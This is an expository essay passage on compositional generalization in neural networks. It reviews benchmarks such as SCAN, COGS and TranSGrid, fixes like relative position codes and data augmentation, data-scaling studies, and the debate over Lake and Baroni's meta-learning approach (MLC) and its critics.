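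Their benchmark, TranSGrid, is the source of the grid puzzles described earlier, in which the network has to find moves that turn one grid into another. Many of the 4,800 puzzles include groups of moves that largely undo each other. For example, if you turn a two-by-two block clockwise, turn the overlapping block beside it clockwise and then turn the first one back, only a few cells end up in new places. It is hard to infer the three moves from the result. The table shows the scores of the largest network.

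| Test | First answer correct | One of eight answers correct |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test set | 79.6% | 80.2% |
| TranSGrid, all puzzles | 55.3% | 61.6% |
| Puzzles built from 1–4 moves | 95.9% | 98.4% |
| Puzzles built from 5–8 moves | 54.3% | 65.2% |
| Puzzles built from 9–12 moves | 15.8% | 21.3% |
| Variant: moves affect separate parts of the grid | 78.4% | 79.9% |
| Variant: network receives all the moves but the last | 65.3% | 78.4% |

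The training puzzles took at most nine moves, so failure to generalize to longer solutions partly explains the 15.8% score on the hardest puzzles, but not the 54.3% on the middle group.

Qi and colleagues made the two variants to imitate older benchmarks. In one, the moves don't interfere with one another. The network did about as well on it as on the ordinary test set, which strongly suggests that interactions between steps are a large part of the difficulty. The other variant supplies most of the solution, as SCAN does. Qi and colleagues report that this also brings performance back to roughly the ordinary level, but it does so only if the network gets eight tries. With one try, the network failed on about a third of the puzzles even though it had only one move left to find, so finding a plan can't be the whole problem. The network may also have lost track of what the earlier moves had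 done to the grid.

TranSGrid tests planning as well as recombination, so a failure could come from either. Scores were still rising with network size, from 37.7% at 44 million parameters to 50.4% at 59 million and 55.3% at 88 million, so a much larger network, or one trained on more than these puzzles, might do considerably better.

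## What lets a network trained from scratch recombine what it has learned?

The first transformers to fail on COGS and PCFG SET used settings carried over from machine translation. *The Devil is in the Detail* (Csordás, Irie and Schmidhuber, 2021) showed that these settings caused much of the failure.

### Longer training and better position codes

Kim and Linzen stopped training each network when it no longer improved on a separate set of ordinary sentences, a common precaution against memorizing the training data. But networks soon get nearly all of COGS's ordinary sentences right, and after that their scores on these sentences can't show whether they are still getting better at new combinations. When Csordás and colleagues ran Kim and Linzen's code without early stopping, the transformer's score on new combinations rose from 35% to 65%. Further adjustments, including to the relative sizes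 of the word and position vectors, raised it to 81%.

The 81% accuracy was stable across random seeds, whereas changing the seed from 1 to 2 in the original code cut accuracy to 2.5%. The 81% may still be slightly too high, because COGS has no separate data for choosing settings and Csordás and colleagues compared settings on the generalization test itself. The improvement was also almost entirely lexical. Weißenhorn and colleagues found in their comparison that this transformer still scored 0% on all three structural gaps.

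A transformer needs position codes to keep track of word order, and these codes matter most for long answers. An absolute code marks a word as, say, the fifth in the sequence, while a relative code marks it as two places before another word. With absolute codes, a network tends to learn the positions where training answers end, and then stops too early on longer ones. Csordás and colleagues tested both kinds on SCAN while varying the length of the longest training answer.

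| Longest training answer | 22 actions | 24 | 25 | 26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute codes | 2% | 5% | 14% | 21% |
| Relative codes | 20% | 12% | 71% | 100% |

The sudden rise at 25 fits SCAN's grammar, in which phrases like "jump around left thrice" take 24 actions. A limit of 25 is therefore the first at which such a phrase can occur next to another in training. Relative codes solved the length problem, but the network could combine "around" and "thrice" only after training on examples that contained both.

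The networks in this table also shared one set of weights across all their layers. In an ordinary transformer, each layer has its own weights, so if an early layer has learned to swap letters and a later one to repeat them, the network may be unable to repeat first and then swap. Sharing weights makes every operation available at every layer. On PCFG SET, shared layers and relative codes raised accuracy on withheld pairs of operations from 72% to 96%, and on longer inputs from 50% to 85%. Part of these gains came from longer training, which alone reached 87% and 65%. These changes barely helped on CFQ's maximum-divergence splits, where average accuracy went from 19% to 20%.

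In *Making Transformers Solve Compositional Tasks* (2021), Ontañón, Ainslie and colleagues tried similar changes on 12 tasks and raised the average score from 13.7% to 52.7%. The largest gains were on simple algorithms, such as adding numbers longer than any in training, where relative position codes raised accuracy from 0.5% to 98.8%. Letting the network copy words directly from the input raised its COGS score from 17.7% to 52.0%. However, no design reached 2% on SCAN's "jump" split. Sharing weights helped on PCFG SET but slightly hurt on COGS.

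### Recombining the training examples

Jacob Andreas's method GECA, introduced in *Good-Enough Compositional Data Augmentation* (2019), creates training examples of the kind that SCAN's "jump" split leaves out. It finds fragments that occur in the same context and substitutes one for another elsewhere, on the assumption that they are interchangeable. In SCAN, "walk" and "jump" both occur as complete commands, so this rule can turn the training example "walk twice" (WALK WALK) into a new one, "jump twice" (JUMP JUMP). *A Short Survey of Systematic Generalization* (2022) notes that the fragments can have gaps, like "picks … up" in "Tom picks apples up", and describes a later method that learns how to recombine examples instead of following a fixed rule.

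GECA assumes that words which share one context share others, and it needs no information about what particular words mean. The assumption is true of SCAN's verbs but only roughly true of English, as Elman's example of "melt" and "disappear" shows. GECA also does the composing outside the network. If the program has already added "jump twice" to the training set, a correct answer to "jump twice" is little evidence of what the network can combine by itself. Standard networks trained on more verbs scored close to 100% on the "jump" split, which is better evidence because they still had to infer that the new verb was like the others.

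### Building in the structure

In the Neural-Symbolic Stack Machine (2020), one of the hybrids that solved SCAN, a neural network gives instructions to a symbolic machine that keeps partial results on a stack. Csordás and colleagues report that hybrids of this kind reached 100% on SCAN, but that methods developed for SCAN had brought only limited gains on other datasets.

On COGS, Ontañón and colleagues had a transformer label each word instead of writing a formula. Each word's labels included the word it depended on and its role, and a fixed program turned the labels into the formula. One of these networks scored 29.9% on modified subjects, 68.1% on deeper phrases and 23.3% on deeper clauses, while the versions that wrote formulas had scored close to zero. So at least some of the difficulty with new structures came from writing the formula. But the designers had also specified which relationships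 the network should label.

The table compares the remedies. The "before" column gives the result of an earlier or simpler network on the same test. That network often differed in other ways besides lacking the remedy.

| Remedy | Test | Before | After | What the designers supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longer training | COGS | 35% | 65% | Nothing |
| Longer training, relative codes, shared layers | PCFG SET, withheld pairs | 72% | 96% | Any operation can occur at any step |
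| Copying from the input | COGS | 18% | 52% | Answers reuse words from the sentence |
| Labelling words | COGS | 48% | 78% | The relationships that matter and the format of the formula |
| Compositional parsers | COGS | 88% | 98–99% | Meanings combine in a tree by a few set operations |
| Symbolic hybrids | SCAN, longer answers | 21% | 100% | A symbolic machine suited to the task |

The compositional parsers are built to assume that an answer is a tree of parts, though COGS's answers themselves are not built in. The AM parser's 98% also depended on two kinds of help that most other networks lacked: word vectors from a language model and 100 examples of each critical word. Trained from scratch on the ordinary training set, the parser scored 62.6% overall but 74.6% on the structural gaps, so its advantage on new structures did not come from the extra help.

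Weißenhorn and colleagues also tested whether supplying a sentence's grammar is enough. They gave BART, the pretrained transformer, each sentence with its correct grammatical tree written out in brackets. Its overall score rose from 83% to 86%, but it still failed on the structural gaps. When they trained it to produce the trees instead of formulas, it got 1% of modified subjects right, compared with 84% for a parser designed to build trees. Designing a model to build its answers as trees apparently helps much more than giving it trees as input.

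### More data or more varied data?

This leaves open whether an ordinary network could learn to compose with enough data. *-CFQ* (2020) found that more training data kept reducing errors on new combinations, but these remained difficult at every size tested. Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025) are more optimistic in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*.

Their task has M modules, each of which is a grid of weights. To make one task, they choose up to K modules, add them together in given proportions, and use the result as the weights of a small network:

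*y* = Ω ReLU(Σ *z*ₘ Θₘ *x*)

Here *x* is a list of 16 numbers, Θₘ is module *m*, and *z*ₘ is the proportion of that module in the mixture. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and Ω is a final set of weights that all tasks share. A second, ordinary network receives *x* and a description of the mixture and is trained to produce *y*. The test uses mixtures that were not in its training set.

The networks did better on new mixtures when there were more modules, or more modules per mixture. They needed more training mixtures as the task grew, but this number rose more slowly than the number of possible mixtures. Larger networks also did better, even though they had more room to memorize. If the network was large enough, it made little difference whether the description was a list of proportions, a sentence like "use module A and module B", or a set of worked examples.

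Redhardt and colleagues also prove that a network can perform all the mixtures to within an error of ε using a number of neurons on the order of

1/√ε + M.

The network can add up the modules directly, using a number of neurons proportional to M, and then has to multiply by *x*. The identity *ab* = ((*a* + *b*)² − (*a* − *b*)²)/4 turns multiplication into squaring, and short straight segments can approximate the squaring function. With *n* segments of equal width between 0 and 1, the error is at most 1/(4*n*²), so the number of segments needed to keep the error below ε grows as 1/√ε. If M doubles from 16 to 32, the part of the network that depends on M also doubles. The number of ways to choose three modules rises from 560 to 4,960, so a network that memorized each mixture would have to grow much faster.

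The theorem shows that a compact solution exists, not that training finds it. Ontañón and colleagues cite an experiment in which nearly all of 50,000 training runs fitted the training data, but only about 2% of them scored above 80% on new combinations. Redhardt and colleagues suggest that training favors simple solutions, which would explain their results, but they leave open under what conditions it does.

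The training set must also include every module, and the modules must not fall into groups that never mix. If A occurs only with B, and C only with D, two different sets of modules could produce exactly the same training data but different results when A is combined with C. No learner could then know which set was right. Even when a training set met both conditions, accuracy dropped if a few modules were rare, but not if a few were especially common. This resembles the problem with "jump" in SCAN. The July 2025 version of the paper was titled *Scale leads to compositional generalization*. A later version added "can" to the title, which is a fair correction.

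In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They trained image classifiers to name two properties of a picture, such as the shape and colour of an object. Each property had *n* possible values, and each value appeared in *k* combinations during training, so the training set covered *n* × *k* of the *n* × *n* combinations. With *n* = 3 and *k* = 2, the networks were nearly perfect on familiar combinations, but their accuracy fell by about 78% when digits appeared in colours they had not been paired with in training. With *n* = 3 and *k* = 1, accuracy on new combinations still fell by 60–80% when the number of images was quadrupled.

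Accuracy on new combinations rose when Uselis and colleagues made the training data more varied, either by adding more values, even with the total number of images held fixed, or by letting each value appear in more combinations. Accuracy exceeded 90% on most of their datasets only once training covered more than three-quarters of the combinations.

The two studies' results are mostly compatible, because they use "data" to mean different things. Redhardt and colleagues increased the number of different mixtures, while Uselis and colleagues added more images of the same combinations. With *k* = 1, those extra images could hardly have helped, because if every square in training is red and every circle is blue, a network can name the colour of every training image correctly from its shape alone. Such a training set also breaks the rule against groups that never mix.

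The studies differ on how much variety is enough. Redhardt and colleagues' networks could succeed with most mixtures missing if there were many modules, while the image classifiers needed most of the combinations. One likely reason is that the classifiers had to discover shape and colour in the pixels, whereas the other networks received a description of the mixture. Uselis and colleagues prove that two combinations per value would be enough if a network represented a red square as the sum of separate, sufficiently independent vectors for "red" and "square". The classifiers needed so much variety because they first had to learn such vectors.

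A robot experiment also suggests that more varied training helps. In *Curiosity-Driven Development of Action and Language in Robots Through Self-Exploration* (2025), robots learned a third of the commands that could be formed from a small vocabulary. Their success rate on the rest was 85.1% with six verbs, six adjectives and five nouns, but 29% with four verbs, four adjectives and three nouns. The larger vocabulary also meant more training commands (60 instead of 16), so this experiment can't separate the effect of variety from that of quantity.

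### When a new combination does nothing new

Adding combinations may also make a test easier without teaching a network to compose. Pruthi and colleagues studied this with sequences of simple functions applied to strings of letters. They trained some transformers only on the final output (direct models) and trained others to also write out the result of each function (step-by-step models).

Written as a formula, composition equivalence means that two sequences of functions F and F′ are equivalent over a set of inputs S if

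F(*x*) = F′(*x*) for every *x* in S.

The degree of sharing between training and test is then

δ = (test sequences equivalent to at least one training sequence) / (all test sequences).

Three of their functions are sort, which puts letters in alphabetical order; filter, which keeps only the vowels; and mode, which returns the most common letter. The table shows them applied to two words in different orders.

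| Order | "banana" | "pepper" |
|---|---|---|
| Filter, mode, sort | aaa → a → a | ee → e → e |
| Sort, filter, mode | aaabnn → aaa → a | eepppr → ee → e |
| Mode, sort, filter | a → a → a | p → p → nothing |

The first two orders always return the most common vowel. The third does so only when the most common letter is a vowel, as in "banana" but not "pepper". If "filter, mode, sort" is in the training set and "sort, filter, mode" is in the test set, a direct model can pass by learning to find the most common vowel, without learning what any of the three functions does.

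Pruthi and colleagues tested direct models on sequences of six string functions while varying δ. In one version of the experiment, accuracy rose.

| Test sequences with an equivalent in training | 0% | 20% | 50% | 70% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.4% | 6.2% | 10.0% | 44.9% | 78.2% |

The near-zero score depends on a very broad definition of equivalence. Pruthi and colleagues linked two sequences if their outputs matched on at least 1% of sample strings, and put all sequences connected by such links in one class. When they required a 95% match, direct models scored 84% even with no shared classes. They attribute this to weaker equivalences that the stricter rule missed. They are probably right, but two sequences that agree on only 1% of strings hardly compute the same function. Keeping such pairs from being split between training and test may also have removed the training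 sequences that most resembled the test.

Their other dataset avoids this problem. Its six random codes each replace every letter with a different one, and no two sequences of codes have the same overall effect. Direct models scored exactly 0% on new sequences of any length from two to six, although they had learned the training sequences perfectly. When Pruthi and colleagues added a function that leaves its input unchanged, accuracy became nearly perfect on sequences of the same length. The new function can go anywhere in a sequence without changing the result, so most test sequences now had an equivalent in training.

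The networks scored 0% even though the training data determined the answer in most cases. For example, suppose the test is "P, then Q", and training includes "P, then R", "S, then R" and "S, then Q". Applying the first of these, undoing the second and applying the third gives "P, then Q".

Networks trained only on final outputs can sometimes compose what they have learned. Redhardt and colleagues' networks were trained this way and generalized well, even though the task's definition requires different mixtures to be different functions. Their task adds the modules together in one operation, whereas Pruthi and colleagues' functions have to run one after another, each on the result of the last. The failure on Pruthi and colleagues' task seems specific to such sequences, where a network has to work out intermediate results it has never been shown.

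### Showing the intermediate steps

Step-by-step models were nearly perfect on new sequences of the same length as those in training, including sequences of random codes. For these models, a new sequence is a series of familiar tasks, because once the model has written down the result of the first code, it only has to apply the second code to that result.

They did much worse when the number of functions in the sequence changed. Pruthi and colleagues trace this mainly to module coverage, which they measure by how often each function occurs in each position:

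D_pos = (1/*k*) Σⱼ D_KL(P_test(Tⱼ) ‖ P_train(Tⱼ))

Here *k* is the number of positions and Tⱼ is the function in position *j*. D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is Σ *p* log(*p*/*q*), where *p* is a function's share of that position in the test and *q* is its share in training. It is zero if the shares are identical and infinite if the test puts a function where training never did. For example, if sort comes first in 90% of training sequences and filter in the other 10%, and the test reverses these shares, the divergence for the first position is about 1.76. A second measure makes the same comparison for pairs of neighbouring functions:

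D_pair = D_KL(P_test(T, T′) ‖ P_train(T, T′))

As D_pos rose, accuracy fell steadily for both direct and step-by-step models. Part of the drop occurred because the method for skewing positions also left fewer distinct sequences in the training set. The effect shrank but remained when Pruthi and colleagues controlled for this. Relative position codes made step-by-step models less sensitive to such shifts, as expected from the SCAN results. Unfamiliar pairs reduced accuracy only slightly with the random codes, unless a pair was missing from training altogether.

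Equivalences also caused trouble for step-by-step models. With the string functions, these models sometimes gave the right final answer after writing down wrong intermediate results, so they had learned shortcuts that bypassed the intermediate steps. They never did this with the random codes.

### Were earlier successes real?

Pruthi and colleagues suggest that many positive results for direct models come from equivalences in the benchmarks. They did not rerun SCAN or PCFG SET, but both contain such equivalences. In PCFG SET, the "copy" operation returns its input unchanged, so "swap copy repeat" does the same thing as the withheld pair "swap repeat" without putting the two operations side by side. The improved transformers' 96% on withheld pairs may therefore be partly due to sequences like this.

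In SCAN, "turn left and walk" produces the same actions as "walk left" (LTURN WALK), and "turn left twice" produces the same actions as "turn opposite left". The training set for the "turn left" split included both of the simpler commands, and the best recurrent network scored 90.3% on that split. The "jump" split has no such equivalents in its training set, because every command whose answer combines JUMP with another action is in the test set. The 1.2% score on that split is therefore a better measure of how well those networks could use a word that had appeared only alone in training.

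The same effect appears in larger, pretrained models. Pruthi and colleagues fine-tuned the language model Llama 3 8B to predict the output of short programs. Its accuracy rose substantially when the training set included other programs that computed the same function, even after they replaced the function names with random strings. On most functions with no equivalent in training, its accuracy barely improved. Real programs differ in too many ways to prove that equivalence was the only cause, but the result is a reason to check the training set for equivalent programs before concluding that a model has learned to compose.

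## Did meta-learning give a network human-like compositional skill?

A network trained on SCAN or COGS learns a single language, in which each word keeps the same meaning. It gets a lot of practice at using words it knows but almost none at learning a new word and using it. In 2023 Lake and Baroni instead trained a transformer on thousands of small languages, so that it practised the skill they wanted to test. They called the method meta-learning for compositionality (MLC) and concluded that it met Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge. Critics have since found many short instructions that the trained network gets wrong.

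### How MLC works

Meta-learning is learning to learn. Instead of seeing many examples of one task, the network trains on many small tasks, called episodes, each with its own examples and questions. In MLC, every episode is a new language:

1. A program makes up a grammar. Four invented words each stand for a coloured circle, and three others are functions, such as "repeat the colour before this word three times".
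2. The program uses the grammar to write 14 study examples (instructions with their answers) and 10 queries (new instructions).
3. It joins a query and all the study examples into one long input. The grammar itself stays hidden.
4. The transformer answers with a row of circles, and backpropagation adjusts its weights to make the right answer more likely.
5. The next episode has a new grammar, in which "dax" might mean green instead of red, or might be a function.

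Over 100,000 episodes, training looks for the weights θ that maximize

p_θ(answer | study examples, query).

The meaning of "dax" will soon change, so it is useful for the weights to store a way of working out meanings from examples and combining them, not the meaning itself. After training, Lake and Baroni froze the weights and tested the network on a new grammar. The network could then learn only from its input, as a language model learns from examples in its prompt.

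The network had only about 1.4 million weights. It was also trained to answer the study examples themselves, which it could do by copying the answer from the matching example. This extra task was important to its success.

Irie and Lake (2024) explain the reasoning behind the method in *Overcoming classic challenges for artificial neural networks by providing incentives and practice*. They argue that earlier networks failed tests of systematicity partly because their training neither rewarded the ability nor let them practise it, and that this led researchers to underestimate what networks could do.

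Other kinds of meta-learning keep changing the weights when a new task arrives. A common one, model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML), searches for starting weights from which a short round of ordinary training on a new task works well. At test, the network does that training before it answers any questions. Goodale and Mascarenhas think MLC is closer to pretraining, because its weights stop changing before the test begins. They also point out that researchers can add new symbols to a MAML network and train it on them, whereas an MLC network cannot learn a symbol that was missing from its original vocabulary. Irie and Lake still prefer frozen weights, because MAML learns only the starting weights and leaves the learning procedure unchanged, while a transformer can learn the whole procedure.

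MLC's limit on symbols matters because its tests give familiar words new meanings, which is not quite the problem a child faces when hearing a word for the first time.

### People and MLC on the same test

Lake and Baroni compared the network with the 25 people mentioned earlier, whose answers came from the 2019 experiment with coloured circles. In one version of the language, "dax" is red, "wif" is green and "lug" is blue. There are three functions:

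- "Fep" repeats the colour before it three times, so "dax fep" is RED RED RED.
- "Blicket" puts the colour before it on both sides of the colour after it, so "wif blicket dax" is GREEN RED GREEN.
- "Kiki" swaps what comes before it with what comes after it, so "dax kiki lug" is BLUE RED.

The study examples show that "kiki" applies last, so in "wif blicket dax kiki lug", GREEN RED GREEN moves behind BLUE and the answer is BLUE GREEN RED GREEN. The fourth colour word is again "zup", which appears only by itself in the study examples.

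Another 29 people saw no examples. They guessed the meanings of seven instructions, such as "fep fep" and "fep wif", which reveals the expectations people bring to a new language. For this task, the researchers trained MLC on some participants' guesses and compared its guesses with those of the other participants.

| | People | MLC |
|---|---|---|
| **With 14 study examples** | | |
| Answers that follow the rules | 80.7% | 82.4% |
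| The same, for answers longer than any studied | 72.5% | 77.8% |
| Errors that give each word one circle | 24.4% | 56.3% |
| Errors with "kiki" that keep the order of the words | 23.3% | 13.8% |
| **With no examples** | | |
| One circle per word | 62.1% | 66.0% |
| Circles in the order of the words | 79.3% | 85.0% |
| A different answer for every instruction | 93.1% | 99.0% |

The MLC figures come from sampling each answer at random according to the probabilities the network assigns. When the network instead always gave its most probable answer, the best of ten training runs got every query right, and according to Lake and Baroni's supplement the average run got 92.9% right. Sampling is reasonable here because people's answers vary too.

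But the match between 82.4% and 80.7% is partly a result of the training. For a fifth of the training queries, Lake and Baroni replaced the right answer with a human-like one, a share they chose to fit the human scores. The replacement either gave each word one circle or came from a grammar in which some functions had their arguments swapped. So the result shows that one small transformer can learn both to follow rules and to break them in roughly human ways, but not that practice at composition alone produces human errors. Even with this help, MLC gave each word one circle far too often. Better evidence of a likeness is that the queries that were hard for people also tended to be hard for MLC (a correlation of 0.79), although there were only ten queries.

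Another experiment in the supplement shows how closely MLC's resemblance to people depends on its training. If "dax" means a red circle, people tend to assume that "zup" means something else. They drop this assumption more often when the examples contradict it or when there are many colours to choose from. Across these trials, 68.2% of people's answers followed the assumption, compared with 98.0% of MLC's. Retraining the network on the same people's answers reduced its figure to 68.6%, but it was then reproducing data it had already seen.

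### Does a set of rules predict people just as well?

Lake and Baroni also compared MLC with symbolic models. They scored each model by adding up the logarithms of the probabilities it assigned to the human answers. Scores closer to zero are better, and a model that scores 8 points higher than another assigns the whole set of answers about 3,000 times the probability.

| Model | With study examples | With no examples |
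|---|---|---|
| Random symbols | −1,926.5 | −1,547.0 |
| Same transformer, no meta-learning | −1,264.7 | – |
| Correct rules with random slips | −538.8 | – |
| MLC trained only on correct answers | −496.9 | −1,218.3 |
| Correct rules with human-like slips | −357.2 | −1,008.5 |
| MLC | −358.1 | −693.1 |
| MLC trained on both tasks | −349.2 | −635.7 |

When there are study examples, a symbolic model that combines rules with human-like slips does as well as MLC. This is expected, since MLC learned from answers with the same mixture of rules and slips. The symbolic model also had an advantage because the researchers gave it the correct grammar, while MLC had to work it out from the examples.

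MLC has a big lead over the symbolic model on the task without examples, where MLC could learn any pattern in the training participants' guesses and the symbolic model had only three fixed biases. This lead makes MLC a better tool for modelling what people do, but it is much weaker evidence against a symbolic account of the mind, because someone could write a richer symbolic model and fit it to the same guesses.

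### SCAN and COGS

To use MLC on existing benchmarks, Lake and Baroni shuffled the meanings of words between episodes. In one SCAN episode "walk" might mean JUMP, and in the next LOOK, while words like "twice" and "and" kept their meanings. At test, every word had its original meaning. For the "jump" split, the input always included the example "jump" with the answer JUMP. The table gives error rates.

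| Test | Same transformer, no meta-learning | MLC |
|---|---|---|
| SCAN, "jump" | 99.27% | 0.22% |
| SCAN, "around right" | 51.13% | 0.04% |
| SCAN, "opposite right" | 100% | 0.06% |
| COGS, 18 lexical gaps | 6.08% | 0.87% |

These error rates of under 1% all come from tests of new words or new combinations in familiar structures. MLC's error rate was 100% on SCAN's length split and on the three types of COGS test that require new structures.

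The improvement on "jump" is large, but the shuffling adds much of what the original split left out of training. It gives the network practice with both the word "jump" and the action JUMP in long commands. It also builds in the knowledge that "jump" and "walk" are the same kind of word, as GECA's substitutions did. For COGS, the researchers specified several classes of interchangeable words, including 406 common nouns, and added a small rule for exchanging common nouns with names. They argue that a learner could discover such classes from the contexts in which words occur. That is plausible, and Elman's network did something similar with "boy", but MLC did not have to discover these classes itself.

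Lake and Baroni attribute the structural failures to a lack of productivity, which they consider largely separate from systematicity. This explanation fits long commands and deeply nested sentences, but not "The cake on the table burned", which is neither longer nor more deeply nested than many training sentences and only puts a familiar kind of phrase in a new position.

### Where the network breaks down

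Goodale and Mascarenhas tested the released network that had the best record, a version of MLC trained only on correct answers. They kept the original grammar and study examples and changed just the query. One of their queries has the form

c₁ surround c_h after c_h thrice

where "surround", "after" and "thrice" stand for the functions called "blicket", "kiki" and "fep" above. The colour c₁ occurs with functions in the study examples, and the held-out colour c_h occurs only by itself. If c₁ is red and c_h is blue, the answer is worked out like this:

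1. "Red surround blue" becomes RED BLUE RED.
2. "Blue thrice" becomes BLUE BLUE BLUE.
3. "After" puts the second part first: BLUE BLUE BLUE RED BLUE RED.

The network got this right in 46% of 4,320 trials, which differed only in the words and colours used. In another 24%, its answer would make sense if "surround" applied to the whole rest of the instruction, although nothing in the examples suggests that it can. The remaining 30% of answers fit no reading. Lake suggested shuffling the study examples in case their fixed order was to blame, and this raised the share of correct answers to 64%. That is still far from reliable, and the change means that the order of the examples affects the answer even though it is irrelevant.

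Goodale and Mascarenhas chose this query because the network had succeeded on a close relative, "blue surround blue after blue thrice". They liken the failure to understanding "Ann introduced Bill to Claire" but not "Dan introduced Claire to Anne". The comparison is a little unfair, since the answer to the easier query is six blue circles, which can't be put in the wrong order. But the original ten queries included one of the form "blue surround red after green thrice", where order does matter, and the network reportedly had a perfect score on all ten. So it seems able to follow this structure with three different colours, yet it often fails when one of the colours appears twice.

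The problem also occurred on other queries. Of 100 randomly generated queries, the network answered 51 correctly under every assignment of words and colours, 24 under only some assignments, and 25 under none. A few of the complete failures may be defensible, because the original study examples settle the order of operations only for the combinations that Lake and Baroni tested, but this is unlikely to explain most of them.

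Accuracy also depended on which colour was held out. On the query worked through above, it was 62% for green and 16% for yellow. With the study examples shuffled, it was 73% for green and 41% for yellow. Training had assigned colours to words at random, so a network applying one rule to every colour should have been as accurate for yellow as for green.

Finally, Goodale and Mascarenhas replaced "thrice" with functions that repeat a colour some other number of times. Every function in meta-training had produced between two and eight circles. The network could learn to repeat a colour two to eight times, but not once or nine times, and its accuracy fell towards the upper end of the range. Outside the range, it failed even to copy answers that were in its input. They then trained new networks on different mixtures of functions. One network, whose meta-training included no functions that produced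 four circles, couldn't reliably learn to repeat a colour four times, even though it had been trained on both smaller and larger numbers.

The failure at nine looks like the familiar trouble with length, but the failures at one and four suggest that the network had learned a separate skill for each number instead of a general idea of repetition.

### Had it seen the rules before?

In a separate critique, *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy*, Woydt, Wüst and colleagues (2025) asked how new the test languages were. Lake and Baroni had set aside 200 languages to check the network during training. Of these, 179 have the same set of functions as a training language, ignoring which word has which meaning. The network might therefore have memorized common sets of functions and learned only to match them with words.

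Memorized functions cannot fully explain MLC's success. Lake and Baroni found 26 functions that had never occurred in training under any name, and MLC applied them correctly more than 99% of the time. But those queries applied each new function alone, to pairs of single colours, so they tested whether the network could learn a new rule, not whether it could combine that rule with others. Each function also produced eight circles, a number within the range covered in training.

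Woydt and colleagues also looked for the languages on which the network did worst and found three, with scores of 41%, 52% and 54%. In the language with the 41% score, the network kept confusing "twice" with "thrice". The only study example of "twice" also contained "thrice" and had six circles as its answer. A person who knew "thrice" from the other examples could work out that "twice" meant two, since 3 × 2 = 6, or at least guess that the two words meant different things.

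These are the three worst cases out of 200, and the average MLC run got about 95% on the same languages. The version that Woydt and colleagues tested had also learned to imitate human mistakes, which may explain some of the errors. Still, their diagnosis seems right. The network answers in one pass and never checks its interpretation against the examples. They argue that a systematic learner must be able to check and correct itself.

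### Which failures matter most?

Lake and Baroni had already conceded that MLC does not generalize to episodes unlike those in meta-training. The failures with one and nine repetitions confirm this. Irie and Lake later said the same of meta-learning in general, and suggested that overcoming this limitation may take larger models and much more varied training. Lake and Baroni do not seem to have published a reply to Goodale and Mascarenhas's tests.

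The concession doesn't cover the failures on new queries in the original language. The failed query involving two blue circles has only six words, and its answer has only six circles, while training included up to eight of each. All of its words and functions are familiar. These failures weaken the claim of human-like systematicity more because they occur where the method is supposed to work.

Nobody has tested people on the new queries. Goodale and Mascarenhas strongly suspect that people would do better, and argue that those who make claims for MLC should have to check. They are almost certainly right about the repetition tests, although the comparison can't be exact because every adult has already encountered things in fours. I expect longer queries would give people more trouble, since they missed about one in five of the original ones. But I would be very surprised if they did much worse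 whenever the new colour was yellow.

### Does the method work on other tasks?

In *Compositional learning of functions in humans and machines*, Zhou, Lake and Williams (2024) used MLC on a task with pictures and again tested people as well. In an online game, 117 people watched cartoon cars pass through factory units, each of which made one change to any car that met the unit's condition. For example, one unit might add a green window to any car without a window, and another might repaint windows. Participants then had to build the car that would come out of two units in a row.

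The order matters here because one unit can create or remove the condition for the next. A car with no window gets one and then has it repainted if the painting unit comes second, but if the painting unit comes first, there is no window to repaint. People got 86.8% of these combinations right, and did about equally well whichever way the units interacted.

Zhou and colleagues trained MLC on other functions and compared it with people on half of the experiment's sets. People scored 85.7% and MLC 81.9%. Further training on human answers from the other half, and on artificial errors like those people make, raised MLC's score to 88.6%. The experiment tests new material more fairly than the original one did, because training excluded the tested functions. However, all the functions belonged to one family (adding, removing, repainting or reshaping a part of a car), and no query combined more than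 two.

In *Compositional-ARC*, Mondorf, Zhou and colleagues (2025) used MLC on grid puzzles in which an object's shape, its colour and the presence of a neighbouring object each trigger a change. For instance, L-shaped objects might rotate while yellow ones move to the right. The study examples show each change alone and each pair of changes together, and the query requires all three at once. A network with 5.7 million weights averaged 86.7% across four splits of the data. The combinations of changes in the test queries did not appear in training.

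General language models from that time, including GPT-4o and o3-mini, scored under 3%, but they had not practised on tens of thousands of these puzzles. A model of 8 billion weights that specialized in similar puzzles is a more telling comparison. It scored 0.7% with frozen weights and 78.2% after further training on the study examples in the test. MLC, a smaller model, had learned to solve the puzzles without changing its weights, and it scored 78.3% on the same division of the data.

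When Mondorf and colleagues removed the pairs from the study examples, MLC's accuracy fell to 21.0%. The network was good at going from two changes to three, but usually couldn't combine three changes it had only seen separately.

### Would matching people be enough?

Goodale and Mascarenhas maintain that even if a later version of MLC passed all of these tests, it still wouldn't meet the 1988 challenge, which was to explain why minds are systematic, not to build something that behaves as they do. Lake and Baroni report how well their networks perform, but do not explain why meta-learning should guarantee systematic behaviour. Vegner and colleagues recommend looking inside a network, which would be a first step towards an explanation.

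Tang, Lake and Jazayeri (2025), in *An explainable transformer circuit for compositional generalization*, took this step with a small transformer trained in a similar way, which got 98% of its test episodes right. Suppose that A is red, B is blue and D is pink, and that the example "A S D" has the answer PINK RED. The function S therefore swaps its arguments. Given the query "B S A", the network finds the first colour of the answer roughly as follows:

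1. It labels each colour with the position of its letter in the query. Red gets "third", because A is the third symbol in "B S A", and blue gets "first".
2. It labels each colour in the example's answer with the position of its letter in the example. Pink comes first in the answer, and D is the third symbol in "A S D", so the label is "third".
3. It looks for the colour in the query with the same label, which is red.

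The same procedure gives the second colour, so the answer is RED BLUE. When Tang and colleagues swapped the position information for A and B inside the network, the part that selects the output switched from red to blue, as this account predicts. They could not fully control the network's final answers, because other parts do similar work.

This explains how one network composes, and matching by position should work for any colour. It leaves open Chalmers's question of why training leads to such a mechanism, and whether it always does. The evidence from Lake and Baroni's ten runs is mixed, since most did well but some did not train successfully. If the network that Goodale and Mascarenhas tested uses a similar mechanism, something must interfere with it when the new colour is yellow.

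### Practice in the laboratory and in childhood

If a network can acquire systematicity through practice with MLC, perhaps children also acquire it through practice. Lake and Baroni accept that no child trains on 100,000 artificial grammars, and they offer MLC as a model of adult skill, not of how adults acquired it. They do see some parallels with child development, since children get better at learning words as they grow, and the ability to combine functions seems to develop between infancy and preschool. Irie and Lake add that children may be rewarded in everyday life for learning a new word quickly and immediately using it in new combinations. But they know of no successful meta-learning model trained on the kind and amount of experience that children have.

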